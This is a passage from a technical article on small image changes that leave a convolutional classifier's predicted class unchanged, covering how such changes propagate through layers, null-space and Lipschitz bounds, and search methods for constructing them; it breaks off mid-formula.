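# Small image changes that leave a classifier's predicted class unchanged, and the traces they leave inside the network

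## What it means for an image to change while the predicted class does not

A class-preserving perturbation is a small change to an input image that leaves an image classifier's top-ranked class the same. The values the classifier computes between the input and the prediction may still change slightly or a great deal. Researchers have studied such perturbations since about 2017, mostly in convolutional neural networks, and mostly to find out how far they can trust tools meant to explain what a network has computed.

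### From pixels to a predicted class

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, for example, takes a colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers, since each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of outputs from the layer below and replaces a negative result with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation. In the early layers, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the picture, and the network applies the same weights to every patch, which is what "convolutional" means. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each of 1,000 classes. The class with the highest logit is the predicted class.

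A further function, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. It keeps the order of the classes, and it depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all of them changes no probability. The difference that matters most here is the margin: the predicted class's logit minus the next highest logit. A margin of 3 makes the predicted class about 20 times as probable as the runner-up, and a margin of 0.1 makes it about 1.1 times as probable. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, write $Z(x)$ for the logits of an image $x$ and $r$ for the change to it. In that notation, if $y$ is the class that the network predicts for $x$, then $r$ preserves the class exactly when

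$$Z_y(x+r) - \max_{j \neq y} Z_j(x+r) > 0.$$

This condition does not restrict the layers between the image and the predicted class directly, and those layers hold most of the numbers. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) lists the layer sizes of a near-copy of AlexNet. The first convolutional layer alone has 290,400 activations, and the seven hidden layers together have about 658,000. The predicted class is one of a thousand, which takes ten bits to write down. An enormous number of different activation patterns must therefore produce the same predicted class, so knowing the class gives very little information about which pattern occurred.

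### Small changes, and the discovery of 2013

Experimenters define "small" by setting a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow. The budget usually limits either the change to any single pixel value or the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. These two limits permit quite different changes. Shifting every colour value in an AlexNet input by 8 of the 255 brightness steps is hard to see, but it has the same Euclidean length as switching about 50 pixels from black to white, which is easy to see.

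Interest in small changes goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong class, and searched for the change of smallest Euclidean length that would make the network predict that class. An exact search is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error for the wrong class, adjusting the weight until the prediction flipped. This worked for every image and network they tried. In their AlexNet examples, the network classified a set of altered photographs as "ostrich", although the average distortion was only 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness steps. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Wiyatno and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that someone has designed to cause a mistake, although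 it resembles a valid input to a human.

A class-preserving perturbation is not an adversarial example in that sense, because the predicted class does not change. The comparison is with the network's earlier prediction, whatever the true label, so a wrong prediction stays wrong. If the target is the class that the network already predicts, the 2013 search returns the original image, since the smallest change that gives that class is no change at all, as Szegedy and colleagues note. A class-preserving perturbation therefore has to come from a search with another aim or be made without a search.

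The discovery also means that a small budget does not guarantee an unchanged class. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, give a theoretical reason to expect this of any classifier. For images of *n* by *n* pixels, they show that in every class except one, all but a tiny fraction of the images lie within a Euclidean distance of order √*n* of an image with a different label. Two unrelated images typically lie a distance of order *n* apart, so the boundary is comparatively close when *n* is large. Their result is of little use for the per-pixel budget, where the corresponding bound is only a constant. Even so, an experimenter has to run the altered image through the network to check that the class is unchanged.

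### Four degrees of sameness

When the predicted class stays the same, the rest of the classifier's output can still change. How much it can change depends on what else the experimenter holds fixed, and published work differs on this more than the common phrase "the prediction does not change" suggests. The example below uses invented logits for a classifier with four classes.

| What stays the same | Cat | Dog | Fox | Car | Margin | Probability of cat |
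|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original image) | 9.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 94% |
| The class | 6.2 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 51% |
| The class, with nearly the same logit | 9.1 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 54% |
| The ranking of all classes | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 29% |
| All the logits | 9.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 94% |

Requiring only that the predicted class stay the same is a very weak constraint, because the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to that class, can still change greatly. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) set out to lower confidence while rejecting every step that altered the label. For a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, tested on small photographs from CIFAR-100, mean confidence fell from 91.6% to 46.5%. Accuracy stayed at 88.1% because no labels changed. For a vision transformer, which uses attention in place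 of convolution, mean confidence fell from 88.2% to 40.4%. The ResNet attack needed a median of about 43 queries per image, so such changes are not hard to find.

A stricter condition also keeps the predicted class's logit nearly constant. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) count two images as similar when their logits for that class differ by at most a set amount δ and the images lie within a set Euclidean distance. They are concerned that if the network scores two images differently, a difference between the explanations may come from the network rather than the explanation method. Read literally, their definition does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same, because another class's logit could rise above the predicted one, but they add that requirement when they generate images. Even then, the margin can shrink sharply, as it does in the table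 when the dog logit rises to 8.9.

Keeping the ranking the same requires all the classes to stay in order. This is a strict condition for 1,000 classes, because they have 1,000 factorial possible orders. Specifying one order takes about 8,500 bits, compared with about ten for the predicted class. Even so, a fixed ranking does not guarantee that the predicted class's logit stays fixed, or vice versa.

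Requiring every logit to stay the same is the strictest of the four and implies the rest. It also seems to constrain the image considerably. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network to reconstruct images from AlexNet's 1,000 final scores, and the results were blurry but had the right colours and roughly the right layout. The reconstructions depended little on the five highest scores and mostly on the small probabilities of the classes that the network did not choose. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reports similar evidence for ResNet-152, a deeper network. Noise in the logits changed the content of the reconstructed image, and did so more for an ordinary network than for an adversarially robust one.

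In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that can run backwards. Its error rate on ImageNet (AlexNet's 1,000-class photograph collection) was 29.5%, about the same as an 18-layer ResNet's. Its last layer holds the logits and all the remaining information about the image, which is not used for classification. They combined the logits of one image with the remaining information from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same 1,000 logits as the first. An approximate version of this method worked on an ordinary ResNet-152. I do not think this conflicts with Dosovitskiy and Brox's seemingly opposite finding, because they estimated the average natural photograph behind a set of logits, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues constructed images that no camera had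 taken.

Jacobsen and colleagues' images show large changes to which a network fails to respond, which is a neighbouring subject. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats that failure as the complement of the adversarial example, and *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) extends it to vision transformers. For small changes, the useful part of Jacobsen and colleagues' work is the formal ordering. If two images produce the same activations at some layer, they produce the same logits, and if they produce the same logits, they get the same class. Neither converse holds. AlexNet's last hidden layer has 4,096 activations and feeds 1,000 logits through a linear map, so the activations can change in at least 3,096 independent directions without changing any logit.

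### Where class-preserving perturbations come from

The simplest source of such changes is random noise, which requires no knowledge of the network. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found no errors in two small networks. Designed changes of about 0.06 made the same networks wrong on every image. With noise of standard deviation 1, the digits were barely readable, but about half the classifications were still correct. But when Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to an image, the predicted class changed about half the time, and at 0.06 it changed 85% of the time. The two results are not directly comparable because the networks and images differ, but the contrast would be explained if the second image was close to a class boundary.

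Another source is an attack that falls short. The experimenter pushes the image towards a different class but stops, or runs out of budget, while the original class still scores highest. The confidence-lowering attack of Obadinma and colleagues does this deliberately, shrinking the gap between the predicted class's probability and the next highest without closing it. The image keeps its predicted class, but with less confidence. If its activations have changed, part of that change may simply reflect the loss of confidence, which makes it harder to use as evidence for anything else.

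The remaining source is a change designed to alter the network's internal values, or something computed from them, while keeping the predicted class fixed. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) describes the best-known procedure, which Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou published in 2017. The procedure repeatedly changes the pixels slightly to increase a measure of how far an explanation of the prediction has shifted, trimming the total change to the allowed size after each step. It then returns the image with the largest shift among those that kept the original predicted class. In one example, the network still predicted "monarch butterfly" while the explanation moved from the wings to some leaves in the background. Chang and Lipson describe an ordinary attack as carrying the image across the boundary between two classes, and this one as sliding it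 along the boundary on the same side.

### What can move behind the answer

The explanation in that example was an attribution map, a picture showing a score for each pixel's importance to the predicted class. Many methods compute the scores from the gradient, which is how fast the class's logit changes as a given pixel changes.

A perturbation's internal signature is the pattern of activation changes it causes at each layer of the network. An experimenter obtains it by running the original and perturbed images through the network and subtracting one set of activations from the other.

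A change in an attribution map does not prove an equally large change in the network's internal signature, or the reverse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the usual explanation for why gradient maps change easily. A network whose units replace negative sums with zero is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border between pieces. A tiny step across a border can therefore change the map considerably while leaving the logits almost unchanged. This explanation summarises constructions from 2019 and earlier and offers no new proof. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also treats the fragility of these maps as well documented and works on reducing it. Maps can also stay nearly the same when the output changes. In the few examples that Obadinma and colleagues show, maps from the Grad-CAM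 method barely changed although confidence had shifted by at least ten percent.

Direct counts of how often activations change while the class stays the same are more recent, and the clearest comes from outside vision. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) examined 699,250 altered inputs that had kept their class. The output of the network's second block changed in 88% of them, and the mean change across all the inputs was 0.58 times the size of the reference activation. Spiking networks compute with discrete pulses, so the figure should not be applied to image classifiers, and the measurements do not show which of the changed activations affect the decision. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) studies the same question in models that answer questions about pictures, using everyday alterations such as rotation.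 The most disruptive alteration, text laid over the image, flipped about 19% of answers in a small Qwen model, so checking only the answers would have shown no change in about four in five cases.

Those cases matter to people who inspect networks, because they usually start investigating when a label changes or an error rate rises. A class-preserving perturbation causes neither, and under the strictest definition of sameness, even the logits are identical. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises the question of whether the internal features that supported the original prediction still produce the high score after the input changes. The label cannot answer this, so an inspector needs a method that examines the network's internals and a way to know whether that method can detect such a change.

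## How a small change travels through convolutional layers

To tell whether a method has detected an internal change, an experimenter first needs to know what change the network produced. A perturbation usually changes in size and shape from one layer to the next. A layer's amplification is the size of the change at its output divided by the size at its input, and it depends on both the pattern of the change and the weights. The individual operations are simple enough to work through by hand.

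### Convolution

The small grid of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position is its filter. The weighted sum is linear, so the change in the output is just the filter applied to the change in the input, whatever the image. Take the one-dimensional filter (−1, 2, −1), which subtracts a pixel's two neighbours from twice the pixel. If a perturbation changes three adjacent pixels by (−*e*, +*e*, −*e*), the response changes by

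$$(-1)(-e) + 2(e) + (-1)(-e) = 4e.$$

If the perturbation raises all three pixels by *e*, the response changes by −*e* + 2*e* − *e* = 0. The other perturbation also changes each pixel by at most *e*, but it changes the response by 4*e*.

Other patterns fall in between. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) proved that a single filter's amplifications are the magnitudes of its Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different widths. The filter (−1, 2, −1) amplifies a wave that repeats every *p* pixels by 2 − 2cos(2π/*p*). The amplification is 4 for stripes that repeat every two pixels, 2 for every four, 1 for every six and about 0.6 for every eight. In a layer with many channels, each wave has its own small matrix of channel-to-channel weights. The layer's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular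 directions, are the singular values of all these small matrices taken together. The proof assumes that the image wraps round at its edges. Real layers usually pad the image with zeros instead, but *LEAN* (2020), a paper on removing unneeded filters, treats the difference as negligible for large images.

Sedghi and colleagues also computed the singular values for a pretrained ResNet. The largest were in the layers closest to the input, and most of the layers they plotted had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more. Many patterns therefore pass through a trained convolution without shrinking.

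Random noise is a mixture of all the waves. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks, shows that if the noise is independent at every position, a filter multiplies its variance by the sum of the filter's squared weights. For (−1, 2, −1) the sum is 6, so the typical size of the noise grows by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, while the alternating pattern grows by a factor of 4. The result applies to one layer at a time. After the first filter, neighbouring outputs share some of the same noise, so they are no longer independent. Two of these filters in a row multiply the typical size of the noise by √70, or about 8.4, rather than the 6 that independence would give.

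Convolution also spreads a change. A 3 by 3 filter covers a given pixel from nine positions, so changing that pixel can alter a 3 by 3 patch of outputs. A second such layer widens the patch to 5 by 5. After five layers of stride 1 it is 11 by 11, which is still only 121 of the 50,176 positions in a 224 by 224 map.

A dense layer, in which every output depends on every input, has no such limit. Altinses and Schwung (2026), in *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, compare the two kinds of layer for independent random weights with mean zero and variance σ². If one input changes by δ, the expected squared size of the output change is *M*σ²δ² for a dense layer with *M* outputs and *K*σ²δ² for a convolution in which *K* outputs depend on that input. The expected squared change per affected output is therefore σ²δ² in both layers. When several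 inputs change, it is usually larger in the dense layer, because every output adds up all the changes. These formulas do not support the paper's further conclusion that each affected output changes more in a convolution than in a dense layer with the same weight variance. The result about locality stands, although the paper acknowledges that the independence assumption is idealised for trained weights.

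### ReLU, pooling and stride

The convolution's output then passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and never enlarges a change. If a unit's sum is positive both before and after the perturbation, the change passes through in full. If the sum is negative both times, the change is lost. If the sum crosses zero, only part of the change gets through. For example, a unit whose sum goes from −0.1 to 0.3 has changed by 0.4, but its activation rises by only 0.3.

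The changes that the ReLU removes can matter a good deal to the next layer. If the alternating perturbation runs along a whole row of pixels, the first (−1, 2, −1) filter turns it into changes that alternate between −4*e* and +4*e*. If the image keeps every unit's sum well above zero, all these changes pass the ReLU, and a second (−1, 2, −1) filter gives 16*e*. If the units have no other input, the ReLU removes the negative responses, so the second filter receives (0, 4*e*, 0) and gives 8*e*. If the image keeps every sum more than 4*e* below zero, the ReLU removes all the changes.

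Noise behaves differently at a ReLU because it pushes each unit both up and down. The weather-forecasting study works out the average activation of a unit whose sum is *z* when noise of standard deviation *s* reaches it:

$$z\,\Phi(z/s) + s\,\phi(z/s),$$

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. For a unit exactly at zero, the average activation is about 0.4*s*. For a unit one standard deviation below zero it is 0.08*s*, although without the noise that unit would be off. Noise that averages zero at the input therefore has a positive average after the first ReLU, mostly in units whose sums were close to zero.

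Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small window. Suppose a window holds 5.0, 4.9, 1.0 and 0. Raising the 5.0 by 0.3 raises the output by 0.3. Raising the 4.9 by 0.3 raises the output by only 0.2, because the new maximum is 5.2, and lowering the 4.9 has no effect. Most changes within a window therefore vanish. Pooling can enlarge a change only when windows overlap, as they do in AlexNet and ResNet-50, which use 3 by 3 windows placed two positions apart. In these networks, a single activation can be the largest in four windows, so its change appears four times in the output, which doubles the change's Euclidean length.

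Stride is the step between the positions where a layer applies its filter or window. With a stride of 2 in both directions, the layer computes only a quarter as many outputs as with a stride of 1, and any change that would have appeared at the skipped positions is lost. Later filters also cover more of the original image, because one step in the smaller map corresponds to two pixels.

Stride can also change the pattern. If the first (−1, 2, −1) filter has a stride of 2, it may be centered only on the peaks of the alternating perturbation, where it gives +4*e* every time. The second filter then receives a constant change and gives 0. The table lists these cases for the same perturbation and two filters.

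| Between the two filters | Change reaching the second filter | Its largest response |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, all units stay on | −4*e*, +4*e*, −4*e*, +4*e* | 16*e* |
| ReLU, no other input | 0, 4*e*, 0, 4*e* | 8*e* |
| ReLU, no other input, then max pooling over pairs | 4*e*, 4*e*, 4*e*, 4*e* | 0 |
| First filter has stride 2, all units stay on | 4*e*, 4*e*, 4*e*, 4*e* | 0 |
| ReLU, all units stay off | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

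The weights are the same in every row. An experimenter cannot determine the effect of a perturbation from the filters without knowing which units the image activates.

### Normalisation, residual connections and the last layers

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. In a trained network the mean and standard deviation are stored constants. The mean and offset cancel in the difference between the original and perturbed activations, so batch normalisation only multiplies a change by the learned scale divided by the stored standard deviation. A channel with a scale of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 doubles every change. The size of a filter's weights is therefore a poor guide on its own to how much a change grows or shrinks, because dividing all the weights by ten would also divide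 the standard deviation by ten and leave the result almost the same. Sedghi and colleagues attribute the complicated effect of controlling the convolution alone to the learned scale.

Layer normalisation, which is more common in transformers, computes the mean and standard deviation from the current image. Changing one activation therefore changes the normalised values of all the others in its group. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to the whole group.

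A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the output of those layers, which are called the branch. The change after the block is therefore the incoming change plus the change in the branch's output. The incoming change survives even if every ReLU in the branch is off, and disappears only if the branch produces an equal and opposite change. Small additions can build up over many blocks, depending on their direction. If each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks added 10% of its incoming change, the total would become 4.6 times as large if every addition pointed in the same direction as the incoming change, but only 8% larger if every addition were at right angles to it.

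The final feature map in ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels. Global average pooling replaces the 49 values in each channel with their mean. A change at a single position shrinks to one forty-ninth of its size, and a change that raises some positions and lowers others by the same total cancels out. Only a shift shared equally by all 49 positions keeps its full size. A ReLU gives random noise a positive average, which can survive pooling even though independent noise around that average mostly cancels.

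The final linear layer multiplies the 2,048 means by a table of weights to produce the 1,000 logits. It can enlarge, shrink or delete a change. Because no ReLU follows it, a given change in the means shifts the logits by the same amount for every image.

### The whole path as one matrix

All of these operations are either linear or, like the ReLU and max pooling, linear as long as no unit switches and no window changes its largest entry. A set of inputs over which the same units are on is a linear region (with max pooling, each window must also keep the same winner). Inside one, the network acts as a single linear function plus a constant. For a plain network, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, write the change at layer *l* caused by a perturbation *r* as

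$$\Delta x^{(l)} \approx D^{(l)} W^{(l)} \cdots D^{(2)} W^{(2)} D^{(1)} W^{(1)}\, r.$$

Each *W* holds a layer's weights, and each *D* is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of that layer's units at the original image. A ReLU unit's slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The product of these matrices is the Jacobian, which lists how fast each activation changes with each pixel. Balda and colleagues derive the formula as an approximation for smooth activation functions. In a ReLU network it is exact for any perturbation that keeps the image inside the same linear region.

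At every layer, the internal signature is then that layer's Jacobian times the same *r*, so doubling the perturbation within the region doubles every activation change. This allows a simple test: if an experimenter halves the perturbation and some activation change does not halve, the full perturbation has left the region.

Most perturbations of practical size probably leave their starting linear region. If one in a thousand of AlexNet's hidden units switches, about 658 entries in the matrices *D* change. For a perturbation that crosses several regions, the exact change is the average of the Jacobians along the straight line from the original image to the perturbed one, multiplied by *r*. The slopes jump at each border between regions, which also changes the direction of the gradients used to compute many attribution maps.

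Altinses and Schwung bound the error of the linear formula by half the squared length of the perturbation times a constant that limits how fast the Jacobian can vary. This bound applies to networks with smooth activations. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian jumps at the borders between linear regions, so no such constant exists, and the error depends on which borders the perturbation crosses.

### How many directions leave the logits fixed

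The null space of a linear map is the set of input changes that it sends to zero. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the Jacobian from image to logits in a 1,000-class classifier has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Each row removes at most one dimension from the null space, which therefore has at least 149,528 dimensions, over 99% of the total. A change along any direction in the null space leaves every logit fixed to first order.

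This result holds only to first order. In a piecewise-linear network, the logits stay exactly fixed only until the perturbation crosses into another linear region. With smooth activations, the terms that the linear formula omits begin to matter immediately, and Balda and colleagues note that perturbations in the null space may require them.

The count also overstates how many directions are useful for changing the late layers. By the same argument, at least 148,480 directions also leave all 2,048 activations of the last hidden layer fixed to first order. If the Jacobian and the final weights have full rank, only 1,048 independent directions remain that change that layer but not the logits. Perturbations in the 148,480 directions can still alter earlier layers, but the operations between those layers and the last hidden layer remove the change.

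As with AlexNet's last layer, a change within the final layer's null space, which here has at least 1,048 dimensions, leaves the logits exactly fixed however large it is. The only restriction is that the activations cannot fall below zero, because they are averages of ReLU outputs. One layer earlier, before global average pooling, the map has 100,352 activations, and changes along at least 99,352 independent directions leave the logits exactly fixed.

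These counts don't measure how far an activation can move within a perturbation budget, because an available direction can have an amplification close to zero. However, fixing every logit is a much stricter condition than keeping the class, because if the margin is positive, a small enough step in any direction keeps the class.

### An upper limit, and why it is loose

The largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix is its norm, the most by which the layer can amplify any change. Since a ReLU never enlarges a change, multiplying the norms gives a limit for a plain network:

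$$\|\Delta z\| \le \|W^{(L)}\| \cdots \|W^{(2)}\|\,\|W^{(1)}\|\,\|r\|,$$

where Δ*z* is the change in the logits. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) takes this bound from Szegedy and colleagues' work on adversarial examples and uses it to certify that no perturbation of a given size can change a prediction. For residual connections and batch normalisation, it points to a procedure from earlier work by others. The reasoning is short. If the product of the norms is *B*, the gap between two logits can shrink by at most √2 · *B* times the length of *r*. Any perturbation shorter than the margin divided by √2 · *B* must then preserve the class.

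For an ordinary network, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared the product, which is an upper limit on the network's greatest possible amplification, with a lower limit, the largest Jacobian norm they found on 200,000 ImageNet images. For a ResNet-50, the two limits were about 40 orders of magnitude apart, and the product was already around 10²⁷ before training.

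The true maximum amplification seems to be close to the lower limit. For a ResNet-18, Khromov and Singh blended the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms to look for inputs where the network was even more sensitive, but the norms rose by less than a factor of two. In a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, they sampled the whole input space with a million points. The largest amplification, found near the boundary between classes, was 144, while the lower limit was 136 and the product was 389. If image classifiers behave the same way, a perturbation that uses up most of the margin may also move the image to where further changes have larger effects.

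The bound is loose mainly because the pattern one layer amplifies most is usually not the pattern the next layer amplifies most. The filters (1, 2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1) both have a norm of 4, but (1, 2, 1) reaches 4 on constant changes and deletes alternating ones. The product of the two norms is 16, but applying one filter after the other is equivalent to applying the single filter (−1, 0, 2, 0, −1), which amplifies no pattern by more than 4. Ten such pairs in sequence have a product of about 10¹² and a true maximum of about 10⁶. Two copies of (−1, 2, −1) do reach their product of 16, as long as the units between them stay on. The product also does not account for what inactive units delete.

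The mismatch grows with depth because the error multiplies. Sedghi and colleagues found convolution norms between 2.5 and 2.8 in a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Even with a norm of 2.5 per layer, a plain chain of 32 layers would have a bound of about 5 × 10¹².

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, considered convolutional ReLU networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and one output, whose sign gives the class. He proved that a small input perturbation that flips the sign very probably exists for such a network, but the proof gives no way of finding it.

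In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) reduced the required length of the perturbation to the order of ‖*x*‖/√*N*, where ‖*x*‖ is the Euclidean length of the image and *N* is the number of values in it. This is essentially the shortest possible. For an image with 150,528 values, it would be about 0.26% of the image's length, ignoring an unspecified constant in the theorem. They also showed that a single step along the gradient is enough, with probability at least 95%.

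The core of the argument needs three facts about a random network, each true with high probability. The output at the image is at most some constant *a* in absolute value. The gradient there has a length of at least *C*. Within a distance of 2*a*/*C* from the image, the gradient changes by at most *C*/3. Its length therefore stays at least 2*C*/3, so following it for the whole distance moves the output by at least 4*a*/3, which is more than *a* and therefore enough to flip the output's sign.

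The theorem is about perturbations that flip the class, but it also bears on those that preserve it. In these networks the gradient barely changes over a distance long enough to flip the class, so the linear account should hold well for smaller changes too. The class flips because tiny changes to a great many pixels add up, and the flip does not depend on the explosive growth that the product of norms allows. Daniely and Mehalel prove that all the singular values of a random convolution very probably lie between two positive constants.

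The assumptions do not fully match a trained image classifier. Neither the ReLU version nor the smooth version covers trained weights. Both need the number of channels to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions, starting at the input, but a colour image has three channels whatever its size. The 2026 proof also requires a fixed depth, layers that do not widen too quickly, and smooth activations. The last requirement excludes the ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result extends to it.

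In *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, Tarawneh (2026) studied how the effect of noise grows with depth in trained networks. "Amplification" here means the change in the output probabilities per unit of relative noise, so it describes the whole network rather than one layer. Assuming that hidden layers neither enlarge nor shrink a relative change on average, Tarawneh predicts that the squared amplification grows linearly with the number of layers. In a residual network, the slope should be proportional to the square of the factor that multiplies each branch before the addition. Dividing that factor by the square root of the depth should remove the growth.

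Small fully connected networks followed the prediction. The slope was 18.8 for plain networks, 1.1 for residual networks with a squared branch factor of one eighth, and about zero when the factor shrank with depth. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not. Amplification did not change with depth in plain ones with 4 to 16 layers. In residual networks with unscaled branches, it grew by about 20% between 8 and 64 blocks, whereas growth with the square root of depth would have multiplied it by 2.8. It did not grow in residual networks that normalised each branch's input. Tarawneh had predicted nearly flat behaviour for these networks because the running total grows with depth while each branch adds a roughly constant amount, so later branches contribute relatively less. These results come from three training runs per architecture.

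These results do not transfer directly to perturbed images, because Tarawneh added independent noise to every weight matrix and to the activations entering each layer, and left the image alone. The predicted growth comes from the rising number of noise sources. Under the same assumption, a change that entered only at the image would reach the logits at about the same relative size however deep the network was. The flat results for convolutional networks even suggest that the average source has less effect in a deeper network, since there are more sources but the total does not grow. Because of the null spaces described above, the hidden layers could still change a lot while amplification at the output stays flat. Only measurements at those layers can show whether they do.

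## Constructing a perturbation that holds the class fixed

To measure what happens in the hidden layers, an experimenter first needs an image that changes them without changing the class. Most methods for making one follow the same loop:

1. Choose a quantity *Q* to increase, such as the number of active units or the size of the activation change at one layer.
2. Compute the gradient of *Q* with respect to the pixels and move the image a small step along it.
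3. Clip the result so that the total change stays within the perturbation budget and every pixel value stays valid.
4. Run the clipped image through the network and check the class.
5. Repeat, and keep the image with the largest *Q* among those that kept the class.

The check comes after clipping because clipping changes the image. An ordinary adversarial attack uses almost the same loop, but its *Q* is the score of a wrong class, and it succeeds when the class changes. Here *Q* can be anything differentiable with respect to the image, including an attribution map or the similarity to another image's activations.

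Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020) describe the loop in unusual detail in *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*. They wanted images that would remove the time and energy savings some chips get from skipping multiplications by zero. Their *Q*, the number of activations above zero, gives no useful gradient because it stays constant until a unit switches, so they replaced it with the sum of tanh(*βa*) over all activations *a*, with *β* between 15 and 22. When *β* is 20, an activation of 0.05 counts as 0.76 of an active unit and one of 0.15 counts as 0.995.

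A ReLU unit that is off passes no gradient, so this objective can't act directly on the units it is meant to switch on. It increases the activations of units that are barely on. Some inactive units presumably switch on too because they share pixels and filters with these neighbours. In the first layer of one network, the sums entering the ReLU shifted upwards. Krithivasan and colleagues think that keeping these sums small helped to preserve the output.

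### Budget, step size and starting point

For VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, Krithivasan and colleagues took 100 steps of Euclidean length 0.01 and limited the total change to 0.8. A change of that length averages about half a brightness level for each of the 150,528 values in a standard input. For the small CIFAR-10 images they allowed 0.9, which averages about four brightness levels per value. A Euclidean limit is therefore hard to interpret without the image size. A per-pixel limit doesn't have this problem. The usual step under a per-pixel limit uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value changes by the same amount.

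The step size determines how well the search can follow a gradient that keeps changing. A hundred steps of 0.01 add up to 1.0, so the VGG16 search can use its full budget only if most of the steps point in similar directions. To help, Krithivasan and colleagues used momentum, adding nine-tenths of the previous direction to each new gradient. A single large step takes less computation but can overshoot. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) used one step to distort a network's confidence, and in some of their tests a budget of 0.005 did more damage than a budget of 0.05. They suspected that the larger steps had overshot and suggested taking several smaller ones.

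Most searches can start from the original image, but not those whose objective is the squared distance between the new activations and the original ones. At the original image this distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and the search cannot move. Adding a small random change to the image first solves this problem. It also lets the experimenter run the search from several starting points and keep the best result.

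### Three ways to hold the output

The loop above rejects any image whose class has changed. An experimenter can also penalise changes in the output during the search, or remove the part of each step that would change the output.

| Constraint | Extra work per step | What it ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | One forward pass | The same class |
| Penalise | Little, since the penalty shares a backward pass with *Q* | Nothing without a final check |
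| Project | One backward pass for each logit held | Fixed logits, to first order and before clipping |

Galil and El-Yaniv's version of rejection halves the step and tries again whenever the class changes. After 15 failures it returns the original image. The final image is certain to keep the original class, at least for that network and that way of loading the image, but the rest of the output can change a lot.

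Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 8 and the runner-up has a logit of 5, and an attack removes 1.5 of margin for every 1/255 of pixel change, which is one brightness step. After one step the margin is 1.5 and the class still holds. After two steps the margin is zero and the classes tie. If only these two classes matter, the probability of the predicted class is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

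where *m* is the margin. At one brightness step it has fallen from 0.953 to 0.818, although the class check reports no change at all. *Q* need not mention the output for this to happen, since a step that raises *Q* can lower the margin as a side effect. When the step is an actual attack on a correctly classified image, a smaller margin is the expected result, according to the linear analysis in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

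A smaller budget isn't a practical remedy, because to keep the probability within 0.01 of its original value, this attack could change each pixel by at most 0.13 of a brightness step, which an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store. Meeting a strict condition on the output usually requires perturbing the image in a different direction, and the penalty and the projection are used to find one.

A penalty turns the search into a compromise. To hold all the logits, the experimenter can maximise

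$$Q(x+r) - c\,\|Z(x+r) - Z(x)\|^2,$$

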